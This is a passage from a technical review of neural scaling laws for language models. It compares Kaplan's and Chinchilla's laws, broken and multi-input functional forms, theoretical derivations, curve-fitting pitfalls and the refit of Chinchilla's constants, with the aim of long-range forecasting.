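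The warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the best training run at small compute budgets. Small models therefore needed extra tokens to get past the warmup. This inflated the best D at small budgets, so D seemed to grow slowly with compute and N quickly.

Batch size caused a similar problem. With about 524,000 tokens in every batch, the best small runs lasted only a few hundred steps. After tuning the batch size and learning rate for each model size, Porian and colleagues obtained Hoffmann's exponent without learning-rate decay.

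Both reconciliation papers therefore reject Hoffmann's explanation as the main cause and give the most weight to what Kaplan's team left out of the count. They disagree about how much this omission explains. Pearce and Song get from 0.50 to Kaplan's 0.73 by changing the count at small scale, and consider other differences minor. Porian and colleagues find that warmup and tuning each matter about two-thirds as much as the count, and that correcting the count alone leaves the exponent at 0.70. Their evidence on this point is stronger because they changed one thing at a time in real runs, with roughly 1,000 times the compute of Pearce and Song's.

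The counting explanation is the best known. According to 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a Chinese news report, Weng's *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026) devotes a section to reconciling the two laws and treats this explanation as the mainstream account. The same report describes a rival account by Diogo Almeida, an OpenAI researcher when Kaplan's laws appeared. Almeida blames the fixed learning-rate schedule, under which the rate fell towards zero at the end of every run and made the loss seem to level off. But in Porian and colleagues' reproduction, the best runs never used more than 10 billion tokens. By that point the schedule has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%, so levelling off at the end of training can't explain the allocation.

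These flaws would matter little at large scale, because the output layer becomes a tiny share of the compute, any fixed warmup becomes short relative to the training run, and tuning makes less difference. Kaplan's exponent therefore described small models fairly accurately under particular conditions, and developers then extended it to models hundreds of times larger.

### The two laws at long range

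Hoffmann's law can be written as a function of compute alone and set beside Kaplan's. With the exponents and the optimal split rounded, the two are

Kaplan: L(C) = 26.4·C^(−0.05)

Chinchilla: L(C) = 1.69 + 514.5·C^(−0.156) + 560.2·C^(−0.1512)

where C is in FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's law | Chinchilla's law |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.66 | 1.91 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.18 | 1.77 |
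| 10³⁰ | 0.83 | 1.72 |

(Using the unrounded exponents lowers Chinchilla's figure at 10²¹ to 2.30 and the others by less than 0.02.)

At 10²¹ FLOP, near the top of the compute range in Kaplan's experiments, the two laws predict almost the same loss. At 10³⁰ FLOP, the loss predicted by Kaplan's law is less than half of that predicted by Chinchilla's. Every thousandfold increase in compute reduces the loss by 29% under Kaplan's law, while the last such increase in the table reduces it by only 3% under Chinchilla's.

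The two columns are not in quite the same units, because the teams used different text and Hoffmann's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens was smaller than Kaplan's. A smaller vocabulary usually splits text into shorter tokens, which are easier to predict. The close match at 10²¹ FLOP is therefore partly a coincidence. The units don't explain the difference in shape, though, because rescaling the losses can't turn a straight line on a log-log plot into a curve that flattens.

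With that caution, a loss of 1.8 nats takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP under Kaplan's law and 10²⁶ under Chinchilla's, roughly 500 times as much. If compute doubles every nine months, reaching that loss takes nearly seven years longer under Chinchilla's law. A loss of 1.6 nats takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP under Kaplan's law but can't be reached with any amount of compute under Chinchilla's.

Kaplan's team had good reason to fit a straight line. On a log-log plot, the slope of Chinchilla's curve is 0.155 times the reducible share of the loss, which gives about 0.08 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 0.05 at 10²⁰ and 0.02 at 10²⁴. Kaplan's line therefore runs almost parallel to the curve near the upper end of the team's experiments. Kaplan's team also left embeddings out of its counts, which hid some of the bend at smaller scales. When Pearce and Song simulated models, leaving out embeddings in the same way, a pure power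 law fitted well, with an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, compared with the 0.057 Kaplan's team had reported before adjusting for batch size.

Porian and colleagues also found that a curve that flattens, a power law plus a constant, fitted the best loss at each compute budget for their tuned models and extrapolated well. They checked it by training a 901-million-parameter model with 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than any run used in the fit, and its loss of 2.943 nats fell on the predicted trend. The same form extrapolated poorly for their untuned models. Long warmups and poor settings each added as much as 0.5 nats at small scale but very little at large scale, which distorted the curve. A forecaster who fits a law to badly tuned small runs can therefore get the wrong shape even if the measurements are precise.

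### What the constant E measures

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". On that reading, 1.69 nats is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. It can be at most the entropy of one collection of text, tokenized in one way. A tokenizer with longer tokens would raise E in nats per token, and a collection with more repetitive text would lower it. The law for Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 ladder has a floor of 0.696 nats, well under half of Hoffmann's, so the two floors can't both be the entropy of language in general.

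The floor also depends on how much earlier text the model can see. Pearce and Song give the example of the first token in a sequence, where the best a model can do is base its prediction on how often each token occurs overall. With more earlier text, a model has more information about the next token, so its floor should be lower.

E is also only a fitted value, and no run had a loss close to it. At the largest isoFLOP budget, the equation gives a loss of about 2.2 nats, half a nat above the floor, and Chinchilla was 0.23 nats above it. E is inferred from the slight bend in the curve at higher losses, and small changes in the fit can shift it a lot. The re-analysis mentioned earlier used the same training runs and put E at 1.82. The 0.12-nat difference is about half the improvement the original law leaves for models beyond Chinchilla.

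The fitted constant E can also include loss that isn't irreducible. If part of the loss fell as C^(−0.01), it would shrink by only 7% over a thousandfold increase in compute. A fit over that range would count nearly all of it as part of E, even though it would keep falling indefinitely as compute grew. Pearce and Song note that a floor may reflect limits of the learning algorithm as well as noise in the text, in which case a better architecture or training method could get below it.

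The evidence for a bend in the curve is thus much better than the evidence for a floor at 1.69 nats. Researchers still call the constant E "irreducible", as Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) do in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, which extends Hoffmann's equation to repeated data and groups of models. For a forecast, it is safer to treat E as an estimate with a wide range, particularly if the target loss is within a few tenths of a nat of E.

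### Why a floor in loss need not limit capability

Under Chinchilla's law, increasing training compute from 10²⁷ to 10³⁰ FLOP lowers the loss by only 0.05 nats. A drop this small can still accompany significant benchmark gains. The law gives almost the same difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU and 10.7 points higher on BIG-bench.

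Small changes in loss can matter this much because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict or depend on arbitrary choices of wording. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the key step of an argument, and that a better model raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 4.5 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. The last 0.05 nats could therefore include ten such improvements.

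The remaining improvement could also be of little use. It might come from learning rare names or the formatting of particular websites. Chinchilla had a lower average loss than Gopher and did better in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects, but it did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

A forecaster's conclusion therefore depends on which quantity they assume capability follows. If capability tracks total loss, progress slows almost to a halt as the loss approaches E. If it tracks the logarithm of the reducible loss, every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, because it always removes 30% of the remaining reducible loss. Hoffmann's equation is compatible with both assumptions. Porian and colleagues make a related point about their own work, which covers only the loss in pretraining, the initial stage when a model learns to predict text. Most abilities that interest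 forecasters do not appear in models as small as theirs.

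## Broken, curved and interacting forms

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws both use a single exponent for each resource at every scale. Since 2022, researchers have proposed equations that relax this restriction. Broken laws let the exponent change at particular scales. In Farseer, a 2025 law, the data exponent depends on model size. A law from May 2026 starts from how the loss should behave when a resource is close to zero or unlimited. All of these laws need more constants than Hoffmann's five, and they usually fit existing training runs better.

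### A power law with a break

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed an equation that astronomers use for curves with bends. With one break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁·f₁)

Here x is the quantity being scaled, such as data or compute, and y is the loss or some other score. The constant a is the floor, like Hoffmann's E, and b sets the height of the curve. The break is at d₁, and f₁ sets how gradual it is. When x is far below d₁, the bracket is almost exactly 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with a floor and exponent c₀. When x is far above d₁, the bracket behaves like (x/d₁)^(−c₁), which changes the exponent to c₀ + c₁. Every further break multiplies the power-law term by another bracket, with three more constants.

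Suppose a = 0, b = 10, c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 0.2, f₁ = 0.5, and the break is at x = one million. Then y is 6.31 at x = 100 and 3.98 at x = 10,000, falling 21% with each tenfold increase in x. At one million, y is 2.34, which is 7% below the original trend. It reaches 1.26 at ten million and then halves with each further tenfold increase, to 0.63 at 100 million. On a log-log plot, the curve is two straight lines joined by a short bend, and the second line is three times as steep as the first. Raising f₁ to 2 makes the bend so gradual that y is already 4% below the original trend at x = 10,000, a hundredth of the break value.

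Simpler forms can't produce some of the curves that researchers have observed. Caballero and colleagues proved that on linear axes a power law, with or without a floor, always falls, and does so more and more slowly as x grows. It therefore can't describe double descent, in which error rises for a while as scale increases and then falls again, or arithmetic tasks on which error stays high and then drops suddenly. A broken law can describe both, and it turns upwards wherever the exponent becomes negative.

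Caballero and colleagues tested extrapolation by fitting a law with one break to small-scale results and using it to predict larger-scale ones. It was the most accurate of five forms on 64% of image-classification tasks and 55% of language tasks. Its error averaged 0.86 times that of the best earlier form, so the typical gain was modest. On a few tasks the extra constants made predictions worse, and in one case the error was about 20%, compared with 14% for a pure power law.

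In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026) measured a clear break outside language modelling. They trained neural networks on datasets of 2,500 to 160,000 metals to predict how each metal responds to light. The data exponent was 0.15 to 0.18 for small datasets and 0.38 to 0.42 beyond a break at roughly 27,000 to 52,000 metals, depending on the network. Doubling the data cut the loss by 10 to 12% before the break and by 23 to 25% after it. The broken law also scored better than simpler candidates on a criterion that penalises extra constants. A shallow line fitted to datasets of up to 10,000 metals and extended to 160,000 would have overestimated the loss by about a third.

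The break in these experiments depended on model size. Networks with about one million parameters followed an unbroken power law over the same range of data, and the break reappeared in larger networks. An equation with a single input, such as dataset size, can't represent this dependence.

### Several inputs at once

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken law to any number of inputs. With two inputs, such as parameters (N) and tokens (D), the straight segments become planes on logarithmic axes, and a break becomes a line where two planes meet. The break's position can depend on both inputs. If it lies where N^p·D^q reaches a fixed value, with p and q positive, a larger model reaches the break after fewer tokens. The law also has a floor, a ceiling such as the loss from random guessing, and a separate limit for each resource when only that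 resource is scarce. Further terms raise the predicted loss when a model overfits or when the learning rate is too high.

The table gives errors on held-out runs, converted from logarithmic errors to approximate percentages.

| Held-out results | Unified law | Hoffmann's form or its repeated-data version | Best simplified unified law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, Hoffmann's runs | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
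| Loss, transformers with a constant learning rate | 0.8% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Loss, recurrent networks | 0.5% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Common-sense questions, recurrent networks | 1.2% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| Language models trained on repeated data | 0.8% | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet image classification, three inputs | 1.7% | 25% | 2.2% |

The unified law had the lowest error on 89% of the language tasks and 61% of the image tasks. But the only outside forms in the comparison were Hoffmann's and an extension of it to repeated data, and neither was designed for error rates on image tasks. Farseer was not included. On Hoffmann's own runs, which are the closest of these datasets to the data behind long-range forecasts, a version without the overfitting and learning-rate terms did about as well as the full law.

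### A data exponent that depends on model size

Under Hoffmann's law, a given cut in training data raises the loss by the same amount at every model size. Experimenters can check this by comparing runs with the same model size but different amounts of data.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, ran this check with about 1,000 language models, the source of the Farseer grid that later researchers have reused. At each model size, the difference in loss followed a power law in the amount of data, but the power law changed with size. They therefore let both its coefficient and its exponent vary with N:

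L(N,D) = U(N) + B(N)·D^(−A(N))

U, B and A are each the exponential of a power of N plus a constant, which makes nine constants in all. Li and colleagues picked these functions from a small set of candidates because they fitted best, not because a theory predicted them. With the published constants,

U = e^(−0.021·N^0.169 − 0.091)

B = e^(88.01·N^(−0.1) − 6.287)

A = e^(−0.124·N^0.123 + 0.424)

and the loss is in bits per character. The data exponent A is 0.46 for a model with 100 million parameters, 0.31 for one billion and 0.19 for ten billion. B falls as well, so the lower exponent doesn't mean that larger models make worse predictions. It does mean that a shortage of data costs them more. Cutting the training data from 200 billion to 20 billion tokens adds about 0.04 bits per character for the one-billion model and 0.05 for the ten-billion model. Kaplan's equation behaves the same way.

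Li and colleagues fitted the law to models of up to 6.4 billion parameters and tested it on larger runs, including a model with 25.1 billion. The law's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for Hoffmann's form. Its predictions were good, but they covered only a short extrapolation. Bryant and Liu calculate that the test runs used at most 5.4 times the compute of the largest fitted run.

The equation gives an absurd result when taken to the extreme. As N grows without limit, U and A go to zero and B approaches 0.002. Any D raised to the power zero is 1, so an infinitely large model would have a loss of 0.002 bits per character after training on a single page of text. This problem doesn't show up in the fitted range, where the equation gives sensible results.

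### Two fits to the same runs

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted Hoffmann's form and Farseer to the same 117 training runs, so any difference in their predictions comes from the equation. The models had 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 128 billion tokens of computer code. Hoffmann's form gave

L(N,D) = 0.2193 + 534.4/N^0.4853 + 76.07/D^0.2983

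with an average error of 1.03%. Farseer's average error was 0.82%. Few people would see much to choose between these fits, but the floor is 0.22 in one and 0.0000008 in the other.

The table extends both laws with 100 tokens per parameter, using the published constants.

| Parameters | Tokens | Position | Loss, Farseer | Loss, Hoffmann's form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 billion | within the fitted range | 0.28 | 0.28 |
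| 10 billion | 1 trillion | about 25 times the largest fitted compute | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | about 2,500 times | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 1 trillion | 100 trillion | about 250,000 times | 0.07 | 0.23 |

In the last row, one law gives a loss three times the other's. A forecaster using Hoffmann's form would conclude that progress on code had nearly ended by ten billion parameters, while one using Farseer would expect most of the progress to come after that point.

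Luo and colleagues then trained three more models, each with about twice the compute of the largest run in the fit. Farseer's predictions were off by 0.1 to 1.0%, while Hoffmann's form overestimated the loss every time, by 1.7 to 3.5%. This is evidence against Hoffmann's form as fitted, because the loss fell faster than that form predicted, but it doesn't show that the floor is zero. The lowest loss measured was 0.254, still above Hoffmann's floor, and a curve with a floor of 0.1 might have predicted the three runs equally well.

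They also gave a theoretical reason to expect a floor near zero. In any finite collection of text, almost every 4,000-token passage occurs only once, so only one token ever follows it, and a model with enough context could in principle predict that token with certainty. But this argument applies to text the model has already seen, while scaling laws predict the loss on new text, which remains partly unpredictable. Farseer's near-zero floor for code also comes from the odd limit described earlier, in which the amount of data stops mattering once the model is infinitely large.

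### Building in the limits

Bryant and Liu began with the limits and built an equation to satisfy them. A model with no parameters, no data or no training should do no better than random guessing. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is a loss of 10.4 nats, which they call L₀. Hoffmann's law gives an infinite loss in all three cases. Their alternative is

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

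where D counts distinct examples and T counts all the examples seen in training, including repeats. The three terms of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. As h grows, the fraction h/(1 + h) approaches 1 and the loss approaches L₀. When h is small, the fraction is almost equal to h, so with plentiful fresh data the equation is close to Hoffmann's.

Bryant and Liu compared their form with five others on nine sets of runs, holding out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data. Their form had the lowest median error in 16 of the 18 tests. On the high-compute runs from Hoffmann's study, its error was 0.8%, compared with 1.5% for Farseer and 2.3% for Hoffmann's form. It did much worse on small models trained on children's stories, with an error of 18%, compared with 8% for the repeated-data extension of Hoffmann's law. A broken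 law with two breaks had an error of 6.7% on the Hoffmann runs, but Bryant and Liu had compressed all the inputs into a single number before fitting it, so this result is weak evidence of how a multi-input version such as the unified law would perform.

Bryant and Liu assume that an infinitely large model trained on finite data would overfit completely and end up at L₀. This is debatable, because theorists have shown that some infinitely wide networks still learn from finite datasets. Complete failure is even less likely because Bryant and Liu define the loss as the lowest value reached during training. In the same case, Hoffmann's law gives a loss of E + B/D^β, and Farseer gives a loss of almost zero.

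For long-range forecasts, the important limit is where every resource is plentiful. The loss there approaches E, which is still a fitted constant. When Bryant and Liu fitted their equation to Hoffmann's runs, E was 1.46 nats, with a 95% range of 0.42 to 1.88. On a set of Porian's runs, the best value was 0.00, with a range of 0.00 to 2.17. Correct behaviour near zero therefore did little to narrow the estimate of E.

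### A break beyond the last run

Extra constants can describe a bend that is already visible in the data. They can't reveal one that lies further out. Take Microsoft's law for the MAI-Base-2 ladder, with its floor of 0.696 and its exponent of 0.177. Now add a sharp break at 10²⁶ FLOP, after which the reducible loss falls with an exponent of only 0.03:

L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428·(C/10²²)^(−0.177) · (1 + (C/10²⁶)^10)^0.0147

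| Training compute (FLOP) | No break | Break at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.124 | 1.124 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.752 | 0.774 |
| 10²⁹ | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| 10³¹ | 0.707 | 0.755 |

Up to 10²⁵ FLOP, the curves differ by less than a trillionth of a nat, so no number of runs in that range would be enough to distinguish them. Reaching a loss of 0.75 takes 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP without the break and 2.3 × 10³² with it. If compute doubles every nine months, the break delays that loss by 13 years. A break in the other direction, to an exponent of 0.40, brings it forward by a year and a half.

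A gradual break would leave some trace, but researchers might not be able to recognise it. If f₁ were 1 instead of 0.1, the two curves would differ by 0.002 nats at 10²⁵ FLOP, or 0.2% of the loss. That is smaller than the average error of every fit to the code runs.

Defenders of flexible forms can reply that an unbroken power law also makes a claim about the unseen range, and a stronger one, because it rules out every bend. A broken law includes the unbroken one as a special case, and researchers can use the data to choose the number of breaks. To fit the unified law, Caballero and colleagues hold out some of the larger observed runs, choose the number of breaks that best predicts them, and then refit the equation to all the observed runs.

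They also have evidence that flexibility alone doesn't explain their results. With enough breaks, the simplified versions of the unified law can approximate any continuous curve as closely as the full law can, yet they extrapolate worse on most tasks. The simplest version, which has breaks but no separate floor or resource limits, had an error of 27% on the common-sense questions for recurrent networks, compared with 5% for Hoffmann's less flexible form. The full law's advantage must therefore come largely from its structure.

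This is a good defence over ranges where someone can check the predictions. It doesn't cover a break far beyond the last run, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge. They simulated noiseless data from a known unified law and found that a fit extrapolated accurately past a break only if some of the fitted points were close enough to the break. Their extrapolation in several inputs at once covers about one order of magnitude, while a ten-year forecast needs about four. Over that distance, a flexible law is more useful for showing the range of outcomes consistent with the data than for predicting a single one.

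### Whether theory can choose

A theory could settle which functional form to use if it derived the curve's shape independently of the training runs. Several derivations lead to a power law for the reducible loss, which is a reason to prefer power laws to arbitrary curves. But they differ in where the power law ends, and none of the three below gives a value for the floor.

Sharma and Kaplan (2022), in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, derive a power law from the geometry of the data. An image or a passage of text has many coordinates, but realistic examples vary in far fewer ways, so they lie near a surface of lower dimension d. A model with N parameters can divide this surface into about N cells, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the model approximates the right answer with a linear function in each cell, its error is proportional to the width squared. The loss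 is proportional to the error squared, so it falls as N^(−4/d).

By this formula, Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a surface with 53 dimensions, while Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 implies 12. Much of the difference comes from whether the fit included a floor, so a forecaster can't use the fitted exponent to decide whether there is one. An independent measurement of the dimension d would help, but only if d is the same at every resolution. A rope looks one-dimensional from a distance and three-dimensional up close. If text has a similar structure, the exponent will change once models are large enough to resolve it. If it doesn't, the power law continues until the only loss left comes from the unpredictability of the text.

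*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead treats a model's knowledge as a set of separate skills, each of which the model either has or lacks. Models learn the most frequently useful skills first. If the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to k^(−(1+α)), a model that has learned the first n skills has a remaining loss proportional to n^(−α). If the number of skills a model can learn is proportional to its parameter count N, the size exponent is therefore α. The data exponent is smaller, at α/(1+α), because learning a skill requires a certain number of examples, and rarer skills need more text to supply them.

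Under that relation, Hoffmann's size exponent implies a data exponent of 0.25, and the measured value was 0.28. For the code study, the relation predicts 0.33, and the measured value was 0.30. Kaplan's exponents don't fit, because the data exponent was larger than the size exponent. On this account, the law would end if the list of skills were finite, because the reducible loss would drop to zero when a model learned the last one. A change in how skill frequencies decline along the list would produce a break. Neither would show up in small models, which learn only the start of the list.

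The third derivation comes from how networks store information. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) considers a model that represents more features than it has dimensions. The features have to share directions, a condition called superposition, so they interfere with one another. Randomly chosen directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, which makes the loss from interference proportional to 1/m. If depth grows along with width, N is roughly proportional to m³, and the loss falls as N^(−1/3). This exponent is very close to Hoffmann's 0.34, and deriving it requires no assumption about how often each feature occurs.

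Interference disappears once a model has as many dimensions as features, so this power law ends at that point. If the features are the tokens in GPT-3's vocabulary, a model would need a width of about 50,000 to get there, roughly four times GPT-3's. If its depth grew in proportion, it would have about 12 trillion parameters. Near that size, the loss from interference should begin to fall faster than any power law fitted to smaller models would predict.

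## Fitting a law and testing it outside its range

Theory doesn't determine the constants in a scaling law, so researchers estimate them from training runs. They usually use Hoffmann's third method, which searches for the five constants that bring the Chinchilla equation closest to the final losses of a set of runs. They then refit the equation to resampled data to see how much the constants vary. Careful researchers also leave their largest runs out of the fit and check whether the law predicts their losses.

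Every step involves choices that can change the law, and many papers don't report them. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey by Li and colleagues, examined 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 23 did not describe how they fitted the curve, 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or compute, and only 19 came with analysis code. Most did not test their law in any meaningful way. Li and colleagues then fitted laws to Hoffmann's runs, Porian's runs and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, changing one choice at a time.

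### Choosing the runs

The runs need to vary in both model size and amount of data. If every model had 20 tokens per parameter, the two would always rise together, and it would be hard to separate the size term from the data term in the fit. Many studies use only small models or few runs. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained models with more than 2 billion parameters, and most papers that reported the number of runs behind a fit had fewer than 50.

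The choice of runs to fit can also predetermine the result. When Li and colleagues fitted a law only to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, its optimal ratio was below 18 at budgets above 10²² FLOP. Fitting only runs with at least 22 gave an optimal ratio above 22. Leaving out all models above about 100 million parameters also shifted the optimal ratio considerably.

Each run also needs suitable training settings. In the survey's own models, the best learning rate was 0.004 at 12 million parameters and 0.001 at 1 billion, so no single rate is best for every size. The fitted law changed dramatically with the learning rate. Using 0.001 for every size gave the closest fit, even though it wasn't the best rate for the 12-million-parameter models, so a close fit doesn't show that the runs were well tuned.

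Hoffmann's second method fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget, but the Chinchilla equation doesn't produce a parabola. One term falls as N^(−α) and another rises as N^β, so the loss curve is lopsided unless the exponents are equal. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines the resulting bias, which can place the minimum at the wrong model size. The bias can be worse when the runs cover a wide range of sizes or aren't centred on the minimum.

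### Counting parameters and compute

Hoffmann and colleagues listed the dimensions of 50 models next to their parameter counts. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the counts from the dimensions with a standard formula, and none matched the published figures. The average difference was 7.4% and the largest was 15.2%. Counting five attention matrices per layer instead of four reproduced 44 of the 50 published figures. All three sets of counts gave similar constants and a recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, so the differences mattered little.

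They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by a factor c leaves the exponent α almost unchanged, because changing the constant A to A·c^α corrects for the error. Adding the same number of parameters to every model changes α more, because it inflates small models by a larger percentage than big ones, and adjusting A can't correct for that. Adding or subtracting up to 40 million parameters, about the size of the smallest model, moved α between 0.20 and 0.48 and the floor E between 1.57 and 1.90 nats.

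Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's advice. That is reasonable for allocating the next compute budget, but long-range forecasters should be less reassured. The change in E looks small next to the change in α, but at 0.33 nats it is larger than the gap between Chinchilla's predicted loss and the original floor.

Teams do make mistakes of roughly this additive kind, for example by leaving out embedding parameters. Using Porian's runs, Li and colleagues found that leaving them out of the parameter count N changed the law substantially, and increasingly so at large scales. Leaving them out of the compute count, or using C = 6ND instead of a more exact count, had very little effect.

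### Measuring the misfit

To compare candidate constants, the researcher needs one number for how far the equation is from the data. Hoffmann's method subtracts the logarithm of each measured loss from the logarithm of the predicted one. For small errors, this difference r is close to the relative error. The method then applies a Huber loss, which is r²/2 when |r| is below a threshold δ and δ·(|r| − δ/2) above it.

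With δ = 0.001, Hoffmann's value, an error of 10% counts about ten times as much as an error of 1%. If the method squared the errors, the larger error would count a hundred times as much, and a few failed runs could determine the whole curve.

Some researchers take the logarithm of the law and fit a straight line, which works only if the law has no floor. Li and colleagues found this method in many papers and advise against it, because it also exaggerates the effect of errors at small values.

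### Searching for the constants

No formula gives the best constants directly, so a program starts from a guess and improves it step by step. The usual program, L-BFGS, uses the slopes at its current and recent positions to choose each step. It can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the fit worse even though a better fit exists elsewhere. Hoffmann's method therefore runs the program from 4,500 starting combinations of constants and keeps the best result.

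Even trying thousands of starting points doesn't guarantee the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, developed a search that guarantees a fit close to the best possible. It divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates a limit on how good any fit inside each box could be. It discards any box whose limit is worse than a fit already found, then splits the remaining boxes and repeats the process until none of their limits is much better than the best fit found.

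They used this search to test the standard method on four published sets of runs. With 3,125 starting points, it ended with a misfit 2% to 180% above the minimum. On the runs behind Meta's Llama 3, the standard method did better with 32 starting points than with 3,125.

The choice of starting point can also keep a fit close to an earlier result. When Li and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's runs starting from Hoffmann's published constants, they got nearly the same constants back, even though the full grid of starting points led to a better fit. When they fitted Kaplan's equation, the resulting law put the optimal amount of training data at a single data point, however they varied the procedure. They suspect this is partly because Kaplan's team reported so little about its own procedure.

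### Refitting Chinchilla

Hoffmann's own fit went wrong during the search. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, discovered this after recovering 245 of the more than 400 runs from a scatter plot in Hoffmann's paper. The position of each dot gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They set aside five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which had unusually high losses, and fitted the same equation to the other 240:

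L(N,D) = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The refit raises the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37, as well as raising the floor. The refitted equation implies an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original constants imply about 70. DeepMind used a ratio of about 20 for Chinchilla, and Hoffmann's other two methods gave similar results.

Part of the problem was rounding. Using 0.28 for the data exponent instead of the unrounded 0.2849 inflates the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens. But even the unrounded constants fitted the recovered runs worse than the new constants did, because Hoffmann's team had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. Averaging made each improvement in the fit hundreds of times smaller. The optimiser stops when improvements become very small, so it stopped too early. A lead author on Hoffmann's paper confirmed this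 explanation.

The early stopping also explains the paper's implausibly narrow confidence intervals. Researchers usually estimate these by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a random sample from their runs, in which some runs appear several times and others not at all, and refit the law to each sample. The spread of the fitted constants shows how much they depend on which runs were included. Hoffmann's team reported that the best model size grows as C^a, with a between 0.454 and 0.455. The interval was narrow because the optimiser barely moved from its starting values on each resample.

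Besiroglu and colleagues drew 4,000 resamples and ran each fit to completion. Their 80% interval for *a* was about 0.05 wide, roughly fifty times wider than Hoffmann's. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of training runs, so an interval as narrow as Hoffmann's would have taken about 600,000 runs.

Bootstrapping leaves out some of the uncertainty because it keeps the form of the equation and the choice of runs fixed. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, E rose from 1.82 to 1.89, an increase of more than twice its standard error of 0.03. Even without those runs, their fit was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

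The table compares the two versions of the law, using unrounded constants and the best split of compute under each.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, Hoffmann's constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.76 | 1.86 |
| 10³⁰ | 1.72 | 1.83 |

Both columns use the same functional form and runs from the same study. The two versions are almost indistinguishable within the range of those runs. But reaching a loss of 1.85 nats takes about 600 times as much compute under the refit, or seven more years if compute doubles every nine months. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the refit also implies training on 16 trillion tokens instead of 39 trillion.

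### Equally good fits

Even after finding the best constants, the forecast remains uncertain because other constants may fit almost as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei give an example with artificial data and a law that has only three constants. Two of their curves are provably within 1% of the smallest possible misfit, but at 300 times the fitted range, one curve implies about 75 times as much compute as the other to reach the same loss.

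They also tested the five-constant Chinchilla form on the four published sets of runs, including the data Epoch recovered. For each set, they looked for other constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard method. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the alternatives differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss. If compute doubles every nine months, that is a difference of about three to five and a half years.

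Some of this spread comes from imperfect optimisation. Mlodozeniec and Frei averaged the Huber losses, as Hoffmann's team had, and used the optimiser's default settings, so their standard fits may have stopped early too. Fewer alternative curves would match a better fit. Imperfect optimisation can't explain the artificial example, though, because they had proved that both curves were close to the best possible.

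### Predictions of larger runs

The best-known successful extrapolation is OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to smaller models, each trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the fitted law to predict its final loss on a private collection of code, and the prediction was close. (The often-quoted figure of one thousandth comes from a separate prediction of scores on programming problems.) OpenAI published a graph of the result but not GPT-4's compute or the fitted constants, so nobody outside the company could repeat the fit or check how much the predictions of other functional forms would have differed.

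Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, described their experiments in much more detail. Developers often train a small model on more text than the compute-optimal split recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. To cover these over-trained models, the team assumed that α and β are equal and rewrote Chinchilla's law in terms of compute and the number of tokens per parameter, M:

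L(C,M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

Here η is half the shared exponent. Over-training changes the size of the reducible loss but not how fast it falls with compute.

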